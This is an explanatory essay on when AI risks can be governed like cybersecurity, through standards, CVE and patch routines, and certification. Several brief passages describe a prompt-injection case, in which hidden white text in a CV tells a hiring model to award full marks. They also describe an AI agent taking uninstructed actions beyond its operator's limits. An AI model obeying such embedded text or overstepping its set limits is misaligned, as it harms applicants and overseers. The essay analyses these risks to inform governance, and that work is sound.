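# When AI Risk Can Be Governed Like Cybersecurity and When It Cannot

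## What governing a risk through security standards involves

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who try to break into them, misuse them or disable them. Since the 1970s, governments and companies have built much of it around standards. Committees agree on written requirements, organisations put safeguards in place, auditors and testers check those safeguards, and public lists record the weaknesses that are still found. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) borrow this approach.

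Security standards may suit harms caused by an adversary but not harms that come from an AI system's design, its training data or the decision to deploy it in a particular place. An adversary here is a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or to misuse it. If this distinction holds, the theft of one model and the unfair ranking of job applicants by another need to be governed differently, even when the same company built both models and the same auditor checks them.

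A standard gives builders a requirement to meet in advance. A law makes conduct compulsory and attaches penalties, a liability rule makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, and a ban prohibits the product or use altogether. These instruments can work together, and laws often rely on standards for technical detail. But choosing the wrong one does harm. If a regulator relies on a standard for a harm that no standard can address, companies collect certificates while the harm continues, and the certificates make it harder to notice. If a legislature bans a use whose dangers a tested safeguard would have removed, people needlessly lose its benefits.

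### Standards, frameworks and certificates

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes standards in the broadest sense as commonly agreed ways of doing something. Committees write most standards by consensus, and adoption is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. Lawyers use "standard" in almost the opposite sense, to mean an open-ended test, such as reasonable care, that a judge applies after the event. An engineer's standard is closer to what a lawyer would call a rule.

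A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how a product must be built, perform or be tested, in terms a third party can check. The USB-C plug specification is one example. In security, the model example is the Advanced Encryption Standard, a method for scrambling data that the US government adopted in 2001 after an open competition. A tester can check whether a program implements the method correctly by feeding it known inputs and comparing its outputs with the published ones. Some technical standards specify only how to test a product and can leave others to decide what counts as a pass. The engineers' association IEEE has a standard for testing the robustness of image recognition services that use AI.

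A management standard specifies the processes an organisation must run, but not the results they must achieve. ISO/IEC 27001 does this for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Two companies can both meet ISO/IEC 27001 and still differ a good deal in how hard they are to break into. A risk framework is looser still. It is voluntary guidance that organises how to find and handle risks, and users choose the measures themselves.

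In certification, an independent body examines a product or an organisation against a standard and states in writing that it conforms, so that a buyer or regulator need not take the maker's word. How much the buyer learns depends on the standard. A certificate under a technical standard is evidence about a product, while one under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company has a working process for managing its AI risks, which is useful but does not establish how any one of its models behaves. West, Hubbard and Friedman, comparing AI frameworks for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy organisation, found guidance ranging from ethical governance and risk management through system testing to formal certification.

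A handful of bodies write most of the documents that matter here:

- NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency without regulatory powers that writes security standards for the government's own systems and voluntary frameworks for everyone else, among them the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework.
- ISO/IEC is shorthand for two international organisations made up of national standards bodies, whose joint committee has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management and terminology.
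- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for communications networks and connected devices, including their security.
- CEN-CENELEC, a pair of European standards committees, is writing the harmonised standards for the European Union's AI Act, which will give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance once the EU cites them in its Official Journal.

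### From a reported flaw to a patch

Day-to-day cybersecurity governance consists largely of two routines. One deals with vulnerabilities, the specific weaknesses an adversary can use, and patches, the software changes that remove them. A flaw from 2026 shows how this routine works.

LiteLLM is a proxy server that connects a company's programs to language models and stores the keys needed to access those models. When a program made a request, LiteLLM looked up the program's own key in a database. Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208* reports that versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7 inserted this key directly into the text of the database query instead of passing it as a separate value. An attacker without an account could therefore send part of a database command in place of a key, and the database would run it. This allowed the attacker to read the database, including the credentials stored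 there, and perhaps to change it. The flaw, known as an SQL injection, is one of the oldest kinds of web flaw and is not specific to AI, although it appeared in an AI product.

Someone first has to find the flaw and tell the maker. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), a machine-written summary, credits a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. The flaw then needs a public name. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program authorises organisations around the world to assign identifiers and publish records, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. The record for this flaw, named CVE-2026-42208, went public on 8 May 2026, when the repaired version was already available.

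The next step is to score the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The LiteLLM flaw scored 9.8. Separately, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw on the day the official record appeared. That record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), lists CISA's reasons, which are that the flaw is being actively exploited, the attack can be automated, and the technical impact is total. NIST's entry for the flaw (2026) lists a federal deadline of 11 May for dealing with it, three days after CISA added it to the catalogue.

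The steps happened out of the usual order. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) records that NIST's National Vulnerability Database added its severity score of 9.8 on 15 July, more than two months after the deadline had passed. Such delays occur because NIST receives more CVEs than it can analyse. For years it tried to give every CVE a severity score and a list of affected products. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add these details only to the flaws it considers most important, and would no longer routinely score flaws that already came with a score. It had processed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025 and still could not clear its backlog.

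In a directive of 10 June 2026, CISA stopped requiring federal agencies to rank flaws by CVSS, because a severity label alone is not enough to decide what to fix first (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies now consider four things: whether the system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives partial or total control. The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. A flaw like LiteLLM's, on an internet-facing server, falls in the higher-risk category on all four, so an agency would have three days to fix it. The agency would also have to check for intruders who got in before the patch, because patching seldom removes them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that agencies have two weeks to fix an exploited flaw if the attack cannot be automated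 and yields only partial control, and longer for flaws that nobody is exploiting yet.

Three days is short for a large department, and some vendors take longer than that to produce a patch, but attackers are quicker. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, recounts reporting a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, on 29 November 2025. The patch came out on 3 December, and a working public exploit followed about 30 hours later. By then the attacks had started. According to SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA's KEV list*, Amazon's cloud researchers reported on 4 December that attackers had begun using the flaw within hours.

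The patch routine is strained, but it works on flaws that are easy to locate, fix and check for. The LiteLLM flaw was in particular lines of code in particular versions. Everyone agreed that a stranger should not be able to run commands on the database, so there was no argument about what counted as a repair. One change fixed the flaw for every user who installed the new version, and an inspector can start checking whether a company is still exposed by reading a version number.

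### From a catalogue of controls to a certificate

The other routine assesses the organisation by its controls. A control is a single safeguard that someone can put in place and check, such as limiting who can log in or keeping backups offline. Standards bodies publish catalogues of controls. NIST's is Special Publication 800-53, and ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls in an annex.

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate first decides which part of its business the certificate will cover. It lists the risks to the information held there, chooses controls, and records which of the 93 controls listed in the standard it has adopted and which it has left out, with reasons. Then an outside certification body reads the paperwork, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what it wrote down. If the auditors find no serious gap, the company gets a certificate,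 usually for three years, with a shorter visit each year. The certificate may cover only one data centre or one product line, which a customer who reads only the certificate can easily miss.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework starts in the same way but does not lead to a certificate. An organisation describes its present safeguards in a "Current Profile" and the ones it would like to have in a "Target Profile", then works on the difference. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi traces one item of the 2018 version, which advises organisations to mitigate newly found vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For detail, the item refers to controls in Special Publication 800-53, which call for fixing vulnerabilities within "organization-defined response times". Each organisation therefore sets its own deadline, the most important number in the patch routine. CISA's directive sets the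 deadline for federal agencies, with three days in the worst cases. An ordinary company may choose thirty or ninety days and still report that it uses the framework.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, follows the same design. Its users set up governance and map, measure and manage a system's risks. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

### What the routines protect

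Security people usually describe what they protect in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that data and software change only in ways that authorised people intend. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An intruder who reads the keys in LiteLLM's database breaks confidentiality, one who alters the entries breaks integrity, and one who wipes the database so that no program can reach its model breaks availability. The severity score includes a rating for each of the three. OffSeq's *Critical React2Shell Flaw Added to CISA KEV After Confirmed Active Exploitation* (2025) lists all three as "high" for the React flaw, which scored the maximum 10.0.

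A system can preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability and still hurt people. For example, an employer might train a model on fifteen years of its own hiring decisions, during which its managers mostly passed over applicants with gaps in their work history. The model learns the pattern and ranks parents who took time off near the bottom of every list. No outsider has read the applications, nobody has tampered with the model or the records, and the system has answered every request on time. The system is secure, in the sense of being protected against adversaries, but it is not safe if safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, including harm nobody intended.

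Patching would be hard to apply to hiring software whose rankings may be unfair. There is no faulty line of code to fix and no attacker to identify, and the software does what its developers built it to do. Before anyone could repair it, someone would have to decide what a fair ranking is, and the employer, the applicants and a court may well disagree about that. Certification would be easier, and the company might pass. A different kind of standard, such as a required test that compares rankings across groups of applicants, might work better than either, but someone would have to choose the groups and the acceptable gap between them.

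Researchers draw different conclusions about standards for AI. Mueller and Yoo argue that no ideal way of governing AI exists and that private, voluntary standards are the most promising "second-best" option. Choi argues that NIST's software frameworks never set a uniform requirement, so they cannot be used to distinguish careful from careless conduct. Scholars of sociotechnical harm, which a system produces together with the people, institutions and setting in which it is used, argue that such harm arises in use and that work on the model or any other single component cannot remove it.

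## Checking how well standards have worked in cybersecurity

The evidence that standards have made computers harder to attack is weaker than the number of certificates suggests, although proposals to govern AI with standards usually take it for granted. A company may have avoided a break-in because its defences are good or because nobody tried to attack it, and many companies that are broken into never disclose it. No authority collects the evidence and ranks controls by how much harm they prevent, so the people who write control catalogues rely largely on expert judgment.

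### What field studies found about controls

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) tried to build such a ranking. They searched academic papers, insurance reports and security-industry reports for field studies of organisations facing real attackers. They kept those that compared an organisation's safeguards with an outcome that mattered to it, such as an insurance claim or a ransomware attack. That left 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, containing 128 variables. The studies measured things too differently for an average to mean much, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

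The strongest predictor was the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can try to break into. Part of it grows with the business. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. But a company can shrink the rest through hardening, which means closing network ports and switching off services it does not need. When the insurance broker Marsh compared firms' answers to a questionnaire with their later claims, it found that firms that did not harden their systems were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as firms that did. For tight management of administrators' accounts, the next best of Marsh's eleven controls, the ratio was 2.92.

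Speed of patching came second, and this result held in scans from two security-rating companies. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim. For those running software that its maker no longer patches, the odds ratio was 3.69, the highest in Coalition's study.

The strangest result was for multi-factor login, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. Microsoft researchers found that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99% for accounts on the company's own login service, but in Marsh's data it was the weakest of the eleven controls, with a score of 1.44.

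Both numbers can be right, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh counted organisations. A firm may turn on the second factor for nearly every account but miss a few old ones, and an attacker needs only one of those. Other attacks don't require logging in. The LiteLLM flaw, for example, let a stranger read the database without an account. Woods and Seymour add that Marsh's clients may be large organisations facing more capable attackers. This fits a Google study in which login prompts sent to a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted ones. Marsh also tested each control without adjusting for the others, so its ranking may partly reflect the effects of other controls.

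Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation runs a security control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws mandating specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion fits the data well. A firm that takes four days to patch and one that takes four months can both truthfully tell an auditor that they patch.

The second half goes further than the data. The 18 studies examined how controls relate to outcomes, not the effect of legally requiring those controls. Even the weakest control on Marsh's list was associated with about 30% fewer claims. In another study, six easy measures, including regular updates, a password policy and two-factor login, were associated with a fall from 80% to 42% in the share of firms reporting an attack in the past year. Mandating those six measures might help, but probably less than that fall suggests, because the firms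 in the study chose the measures themselves.

Woods and Seymour are more persuasive on poorly targeted mandates. They object to rules such as "patch everything within so many days" because attackers never use about 95% of known vulnerabilities, so most of the patching would be wasted. CISA's 2026 directive avoids much of this problem by saving its shortest deadline for the most dangerous cases.

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Firms with multi-factor login were less likely to pay a ransom (69% paid, against 81% of firms without it), but a login check does nothing to help a firm restore its files, so those firms were presumably better run in other ways too. Bias can also make controls look less effective than they are. Financial firms invest heavily in controls but still suffer many attacks because attackers target them.

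The insurance industry produced most of the evidence, without ordinary peer review and often without full details of the method. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the measures that performed best, patching and hardening, are hard for anyone to sell. That is a fair point about commercial bias, but they also describe a bias it does not remove. Outside scans detect only internet-facing machines, so researchers have studied those machines most.

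### Cyber Essentials and the claims gap

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closer to a test of a whole standard. It covers five technical areas: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control, and malware protection. At the basic level, a firm assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. The "Plus" level adds independent testing of the firm's systems. The scheme is more like a technical standard than ISO/IEC 27001 is, because it names safeguards that every certified firm must have.

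In the best-known study of the Cyber Essentials controls, Such and colleagues invented four companies and their networks. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand real ones and found that 137 could affect the companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with all but two of these (98.5%).

Woods and Seymour give two reasons not to expect certified firms to suffer 98.5% fewer attacks. The study assumed that firms install patches promptly, which many do not. It also gave every vulnerability the same weight, while attackers pick the few that offer the most access for the least effort. If attackers favoured the two vulnerabilities that the controls did not stop, the controls would be much less useful than the percentage implies. The study is still good evidence that the five areas cover the right kinds of flaw.

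DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the British technology ministry commissioned from a consultancy, cites 2022 insurance figures from real firms. In these figures, organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims than those with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave a newer figure of 92% when the government published the evaluation.

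Part of that gap may arise because careful firms are more likely to apply for certification. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, careless firms have a 6% chance, and certification has no effect on either. Suppose also that careful firms make up 90% of certified firms but only 20% of the others.

| Group of 10,000 firms | Claims from careful firms | Claims from careless firms | Total |
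|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 9,000 × 1% = 90 | 1,000 × 6% = 60 | 150 |
| Not certified | 2,000 × 1% = 20 | 8,000 × 6% = 480 | 500 |

Certified firms make 70% fewer claims than the others, so the certificate appears very effective even though it has no effect. Now suppose it halves every certified firm's risk. The certified group then makes 75 claims instead of 150, which is 85% fewer than the other group's 500. A minister could truthfully announce the 85% figure, but a firm considering certification should expect its own risk to fall by 50%.

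These numbers are invented, but the real scheme shows signs of the same pattern. DSIT reports that certified organisations thought it highly likely they would have put the controls in place anyway. They also rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held the certificate, although some of that worry may come from what they learned while certifying. A better test would follow firms that had little choice about certifying, such as the 35% of certified organisations in the survey that first applied mainly because a government contract required it. Comparing their claims before and after certification, with uncertified firms over the same years as a check, would remove much of the problem.

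Low uptake limits how much the scheme can do for the country, however good its controls are. At the end of February 2024, just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, or about 0.6%. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, told The Record that it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money with so few takers. A group of large banks has since promised to include the certificate in their requirements for suppliers, which would raise the number of certified organisations and bring in more firms that had not volunteered.

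In the evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the data are self-reported, but the result is what one would expect from a management standard. It matters for choosing between kinds of standard because it suggests that a sound process can still leave basic gaps.

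### Sixty years of government evaluation

Governments have also tried testing products before anyone buys them. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the whole effort to set security standards and test against them "at best a partial success". That effort began in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one computer at once. A locked door had protected earlier machines, but military and intelligence agencies now had to stop ordinary users from reading secret files on a computer they shared.

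*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. The command wanted to keep records of both on one system that staff without security clearance could use. A Pentagon task force chaired by Willis Ware reported in 1970 that the technology of the time could not do this safely.

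In 1972 a second panel proposed doing this with a reference monitor, a part of the system that would check every request for data against the security rules. It would have to resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These requirements were precise enough for a third party to check. The Air Force tried to build a reference monitor into an operating system called Multics, but the funding collapsed and the project ended in 1976.

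The Pentagon then switched to a scheme in which it would publish criteria, computer makers would design commercial products to meet them, and government evaluators would examine the results. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, took this on in 1981 and issued the criteria in 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. Government and industry spent heavily on the scheme, but Lipner writes that in the end they largely abandoned both it and the security model behind it.

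One weakness began with the 1972 panel's report, which hardly mentioned that the government was only one of computer makers' many customers. The report assumed that the government would specify a secure system and suppliers would build it. The model was also designed for a military problem, keeping classified data from people without clearance, while banks and hospitals had other security needs. In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, Baker draws the wider lesson from such histories that early choices in a testing regime carry the "DNA" of their moment and are hard to undo later.

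In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their evaluation schemes into the Common Criteria. A maker writes down the security properties it claims for a product and pays an approved laboratory to check them, so the certificate depends on what the maker chose to claim. An evaluation can cost $100,000 and covers a particular version. This conflicts with the field evidence on patching, because software that gets frequent fixes soon differs from the version the laboratory examined. The Common Criteria are still in use, but buyers now care at least as much about how a maker handles flaws after the sale as about certification.

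### NIST's retreat from firm standards

NIST had a similar experience with software development. In 1965 Congress told the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. Choi counts 27 standards in the first ten years, most on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. Each took about three years, or five if NIST worked with an industry body.

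NIST set standards too slowly for programming languages. It adopted COBOL, a language for business programs, in 1972 and added no other until 1980. For a time it told agencies to use only approved languages. Programmers ignored the rule, companies such as Microsoft and Apple chose newer and more capable languages, and NIST dropped the restriction in the mid-1980s.

Its more ambitious standards covered the whole process of making software. A 1976 standard explained how to document a program at every stage, and a 1983 one asked developers for a detailed testing plan before they wrote any code. Software projects usually change too quickly for that much advance planning. Developers who planned everything first ran late and over budget, and often built features that users did not need. Six years after the documentation standard appeared, NIST held a workshop and learned that many software users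 did not know the standard existed. Many attendees thought that following it produced nothing useful.

Choi thinks the most damaging problem was that experts could not agree on how to produce good software. NIST therefore let each project use its own judgment, and compliance came to mean writing a justification for whatever the developers had decided to do. When NIST returned to the field after a presidential order in 2013, it wrote risk frameworks instead, first for cybersecurity and later for AI.

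NIST's software standards may be vague for other reasons. NIST may have held back to avoid hampering a young industry, and since 1995 federal law has directed agencies to prefer standards written by private bodies. Choi answers that NIST has studied software for half a century, a long time to hold back for a young industry's sake, and that its software standards were already vague in the 1980s, before the law changed. This answer is convincing for standards that try to cover all of software development, but it does not show that a narrow security requirement must fail.

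Choi also discusses a 2002 law that required federal agencies to assess their security risks and document their controls. Critics called the result a paperwork drill and pointed out that security incidents at agencies rose by more than 1,100% between 2006 and 2014. The complaint about paperwork is stronger. Incident counts also rise when attackers become more active or agencies get better at detecting incidents, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the law helped.

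### Why encryption was different

In the same years, NIST produced one of the most successful standards in computing, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). NIST asked the public for encryption methods in 1973 and 1974, received one usable candidate, from an IBM researcher, and published it as the standard in 1977. By the early 1990s, DES was the most widely used encryption method in the world. By 1998, faster computers had made it obsolete. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has been even more successful, and one estimate puts its economic benefit at $250 billion.

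Encryption is well suited to standards because an encryption method does only one thing. Mathematicians can compare the strength and speed of two candidate methods, but nobody can compare two ways of managing a software project in the same way. Testers can also check whether any product follows the chosen method.

A precise standard can still be a bad one. In the 1990s the NSA had NIST publish an encryption standard, known as the Clipper Chip, under which the government would hold master keys to users' messages. Of the public comments, 318 opposed it and two supported it. The standard failed in the market despite strong government backing.

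A later case did more damage because the weakness was secret. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG for making encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the random numbers can work out the keys. Researchers soon suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness that would let it predict them, but NIST withdrew its support only in 2013, after leaked documents supported their suspicion. Until then, a product that used the generator exactly as specified would have passed its conformance test, because the test checked the product against the standard and the weakness was in the standard itself.

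Even a sound encryption standard protects only what it covers. A firm can encrypt its traffic correctly and still store its keys in a database that outsiders can read.

### The vulnerability databases in 2026

Woods and Seymour cite government funding for shared lists, such as the CVE records and the catalogue of exploited flaws, as a success. They suggest that these lists may partly explain why fast patching works so well. Since their review appeared in 2024, AI has put the lists under great strain.

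The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing programme, the best-known of these efforts, accounts for only 442 entries, or about 0.5%. The other AI-assisted discoveries come from many researchers and companies using their own tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover.

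In April, NIST had already given up on analysing every entry, and the agency's Harold Booth said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported. Even at its record 2025 pace, NIST could have handled fewer than half of this year's entries.

Some of the entries are also false. The security company JFrog examined 55 from a single page on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these entries still reached the US government's official database, and that one entry received the maximum severity score of 10. People who look for the flaws spend almost as much time on a false entry as on a real one, and AI can write false entries far faster than people can check them.

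A rise in known flaws doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because most of these flaws were in the software before anyone listed them, and defenders can repair the ones they find first. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%. As the total doubles, the number exploited would roughly double too, from about 670 of the flaws from 2025 to 1,400 of those from 2026. A security team that could identify those 1,400 in time could leave most of the others for later, which makes the catalogue of exploited flaws more valuable than before and a complete list less valuable.

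Repairing the flaws has become the harder part. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. In mid-November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the US aviation regulator all had outages within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, take these outages as a sign that hurried patches are breaking things. If so, patching speed may become a weaker guide to security, because the studies that ranked it highly date from years when firms had far fewer patches to test.

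NIST and CISA are trying to adapt. NIST asked the public in August how to modernise its database, and *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes to the whole system in reply. CISA has a new framework for the CVE programme, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examined how it affects businesses. It is too early to tell whether either effort will be enough.

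### The conditions under which security standards worked

Security standards have worked best on well-defined technology that different testers would judge in the same way. In the 1970s, for example, compilers (programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions) from different makers could treat the same COBOL program differently. NIST could easily judge whether a compiler worked, although it could not say what good documentation was. It tested compilers against the COBOL standard, and COBOL became the leading language in the federal government.

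Requiring people to use a standard worked less well than getting experts to agree on it. The US Department of Defense developed the programming language Ada to improve the quality of code, and ordered its projects to use it. Choi records that many projects ignored the order or got round it, even in an organisation used to obeying orders. After fifteen years Ada had about 2% of the software market. By contrast, the encryption standards spread well beyond the agencies that had to use them, because outside experts could examine the method and satisfy themselves that it was good. Experts have to keep examining a standard after it is published, and someone must have the power to withdraw it when they find a fault.

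A standard only helps against an adversary's deliberate attack if the attack passes through something the standard controls. Woods and Seymour give the example of a criminal who uses AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or face. None of the controls in their review would help, because the criminal never needs to enter the company's network.

Finally, organisations have to maintain their security after they are certified, because attackers change their methods and software acquires new flaws. A standard that sets a fixed list of safeguards loses value unless the organisation keeps patching its software and shutting down services it does not use. A regulator can check for this by measuring how long dangerous flaws stay unpatched and how many services are reachable from the internet. It can then compare those figures, and security incidents, before and after the standard takes effect.

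## Sorting an AI risk by its cause and by what can be tested

The encryption standards succeeded because experts agreed on what a good method was and testers could check any product against it. A single AI product can pose several risks, and these conditions may hold for only some of them. Anyone choosing how to govern the product therefore has to sort its risks first.

Imagine a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool runs on a language model, which the company trained on supermarkets' past hiring decisions, and the company sells it for choosing shop assistants. The tool reads each CV and gives the applicant a score out of 100, and the employer interviews the people at the top of the list. It fails in three ways:

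- An applicant adds a line of white text, invisible on the page, telling the model to give this CV full marks, and the model obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- The tool has picked up the supermarket managers' bias against gaps in a work history, so it gives low scores to parents who took time off.
- A chain of care homes buys the tool and uses it to hire night carers. The tool has learned what supermarkets look for, which is a poor guide to who should be alone at night with frail residents.

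### How NIST's framework sorts risks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) sorts risks by the qualities a trustworthy AI system should have: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed. On this list, the hidden text is a security failure and the low scores for parents are a fairness failure. The care homes' mistake is mainly a validity failure, because the scores do not measure what the homes want to know.

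The list helps companies notice risks. NIST also recognises that risks can come from who operates a system and the setting they use it in, as in the care homes. But the list doesn't show which risks a technical standard would reduce. It puts security and fairness side by side, although achieving them takes quite different work. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that NIST sends its readers to transport and healthcare for lessons on safety, and to its Cybersecurity Framework for security.

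The framework is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0 and lists no successor, though in April 2026 the agency published a concept note on adapting the framework to critical infrastructure. The plan's list does not mention bias by name, so fairness could remain one of the qualities, perhaps with less guidance on measuring unequal treatment.

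### Five questions to ask about a risk

The following questions are more useful for deciding whether a standard will help:

1. What sets off the harm: an attacker, the system itself, or a choice by its designer or deployer?
2. Can people define failure without first settling a dispute over values?
3. Can a tester find the failure in the component, or only when the system is in use?
4. Is there a fix whose success someone can check, and how long does it hold?
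5. Can those able to act be made to bear the cost if they don't?

### What sets off the harm

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from communications to explain why the cause matters. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that may garble it. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong on the way. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key she shares with Bob. The same damage to a message can therefore call for a different defence depending on whether noise or Eve caused it.

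Lin and colleagues distinguish the two fields by intent, with security covering deliberate attacks and safety covering unintended harm. A security problem has an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability. In the hidden text case, the asset is the ranking, the adversary is the applicant, and the vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably tell a CV it should assess from an instruction it should follow. The low scores for parents involve no adversary. They result from the designer's choice of training data, and the care homes' problem results from a deployer's choice of how to use the system.

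The system itself sets off the harm when it does something nobody asked for. This would happen if the hiring tool could send email and began rejecting applicants before the employer had looked at the list. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for an AI agent's uninstructed action that breaks the limits its operator set.

Intent can be hard to judge. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In hiring, an applicant might copy phrases from the job advertisement into a CV because a careers adviser recommended it. The company can check whether the added phrases change the score of an otherwise identical CV without first deciding whether the applicant is an attacker.

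### The dispute over safety and security

Another way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of the harm. On this view, safety means stopping a system from harming the world, and security means stopping outsiders from harming the system. Qi and colleagues use this distinction, as does *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two because the everyday word, *anquan*, covers both.

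Tests based on intent and direction usually classify a risk the same way, but they can give different results for misuse. Suppose an employer learns that the hiring tool marks down parents and buys it for that reason. The employer is deliberately exploiting a weakness, so the intent test treats this as a security problem. But nobody has attacked the tool, and the people it harms are outside it, so the direction test treats it as a safety problem. Direction is the better guide to a remedy here, because security controls protect a system's owner from outsiders and would not protect parents from the employer.

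Qi and colleagues want one risk process that explicitly covers both accidents and attacks. They worry that researchers might call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these cover attacks, while legislators who take safety to mean preventing accidents write rules that leave attacks out. They also want each safeguard judged separately against accidents and against attacks. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, for example, reduces accidental harm even though determined users can get around it, so someone who looked only at attacks would wrongly call the training useless. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI agents, treating safety as the overall aim and security as the part of it that deals with adversaries.

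Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that threat modelling, the security practice of working out who might attack a system and how, is unsuited to measuring the harm a system itself causes. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits and dated it 7 March 2023. Qi and colleagues cited it in 2024, although it did not appear on a preprint archive until June 2026.

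Some AI researchers had proposed paying people to report harmful behaviour in AI systems and ranking the reports with scoring methods from security, such as CVSS. Khlaaf objects that these methods rate individual vulnerabilities and do not examine a system's design. The hiring tool's bias against parents, for example, does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it would score zero out of ten under CVSS, no matter how many parents it kept out of work.

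Khlaaf also thinks AI companies have borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity without its meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting the model, which Khlaaf would call stress testing. If a vendor says it has red-teamed its hiring tool, a buyer should ask what the testers did, since they may not have checked whether the company would notice an attack.

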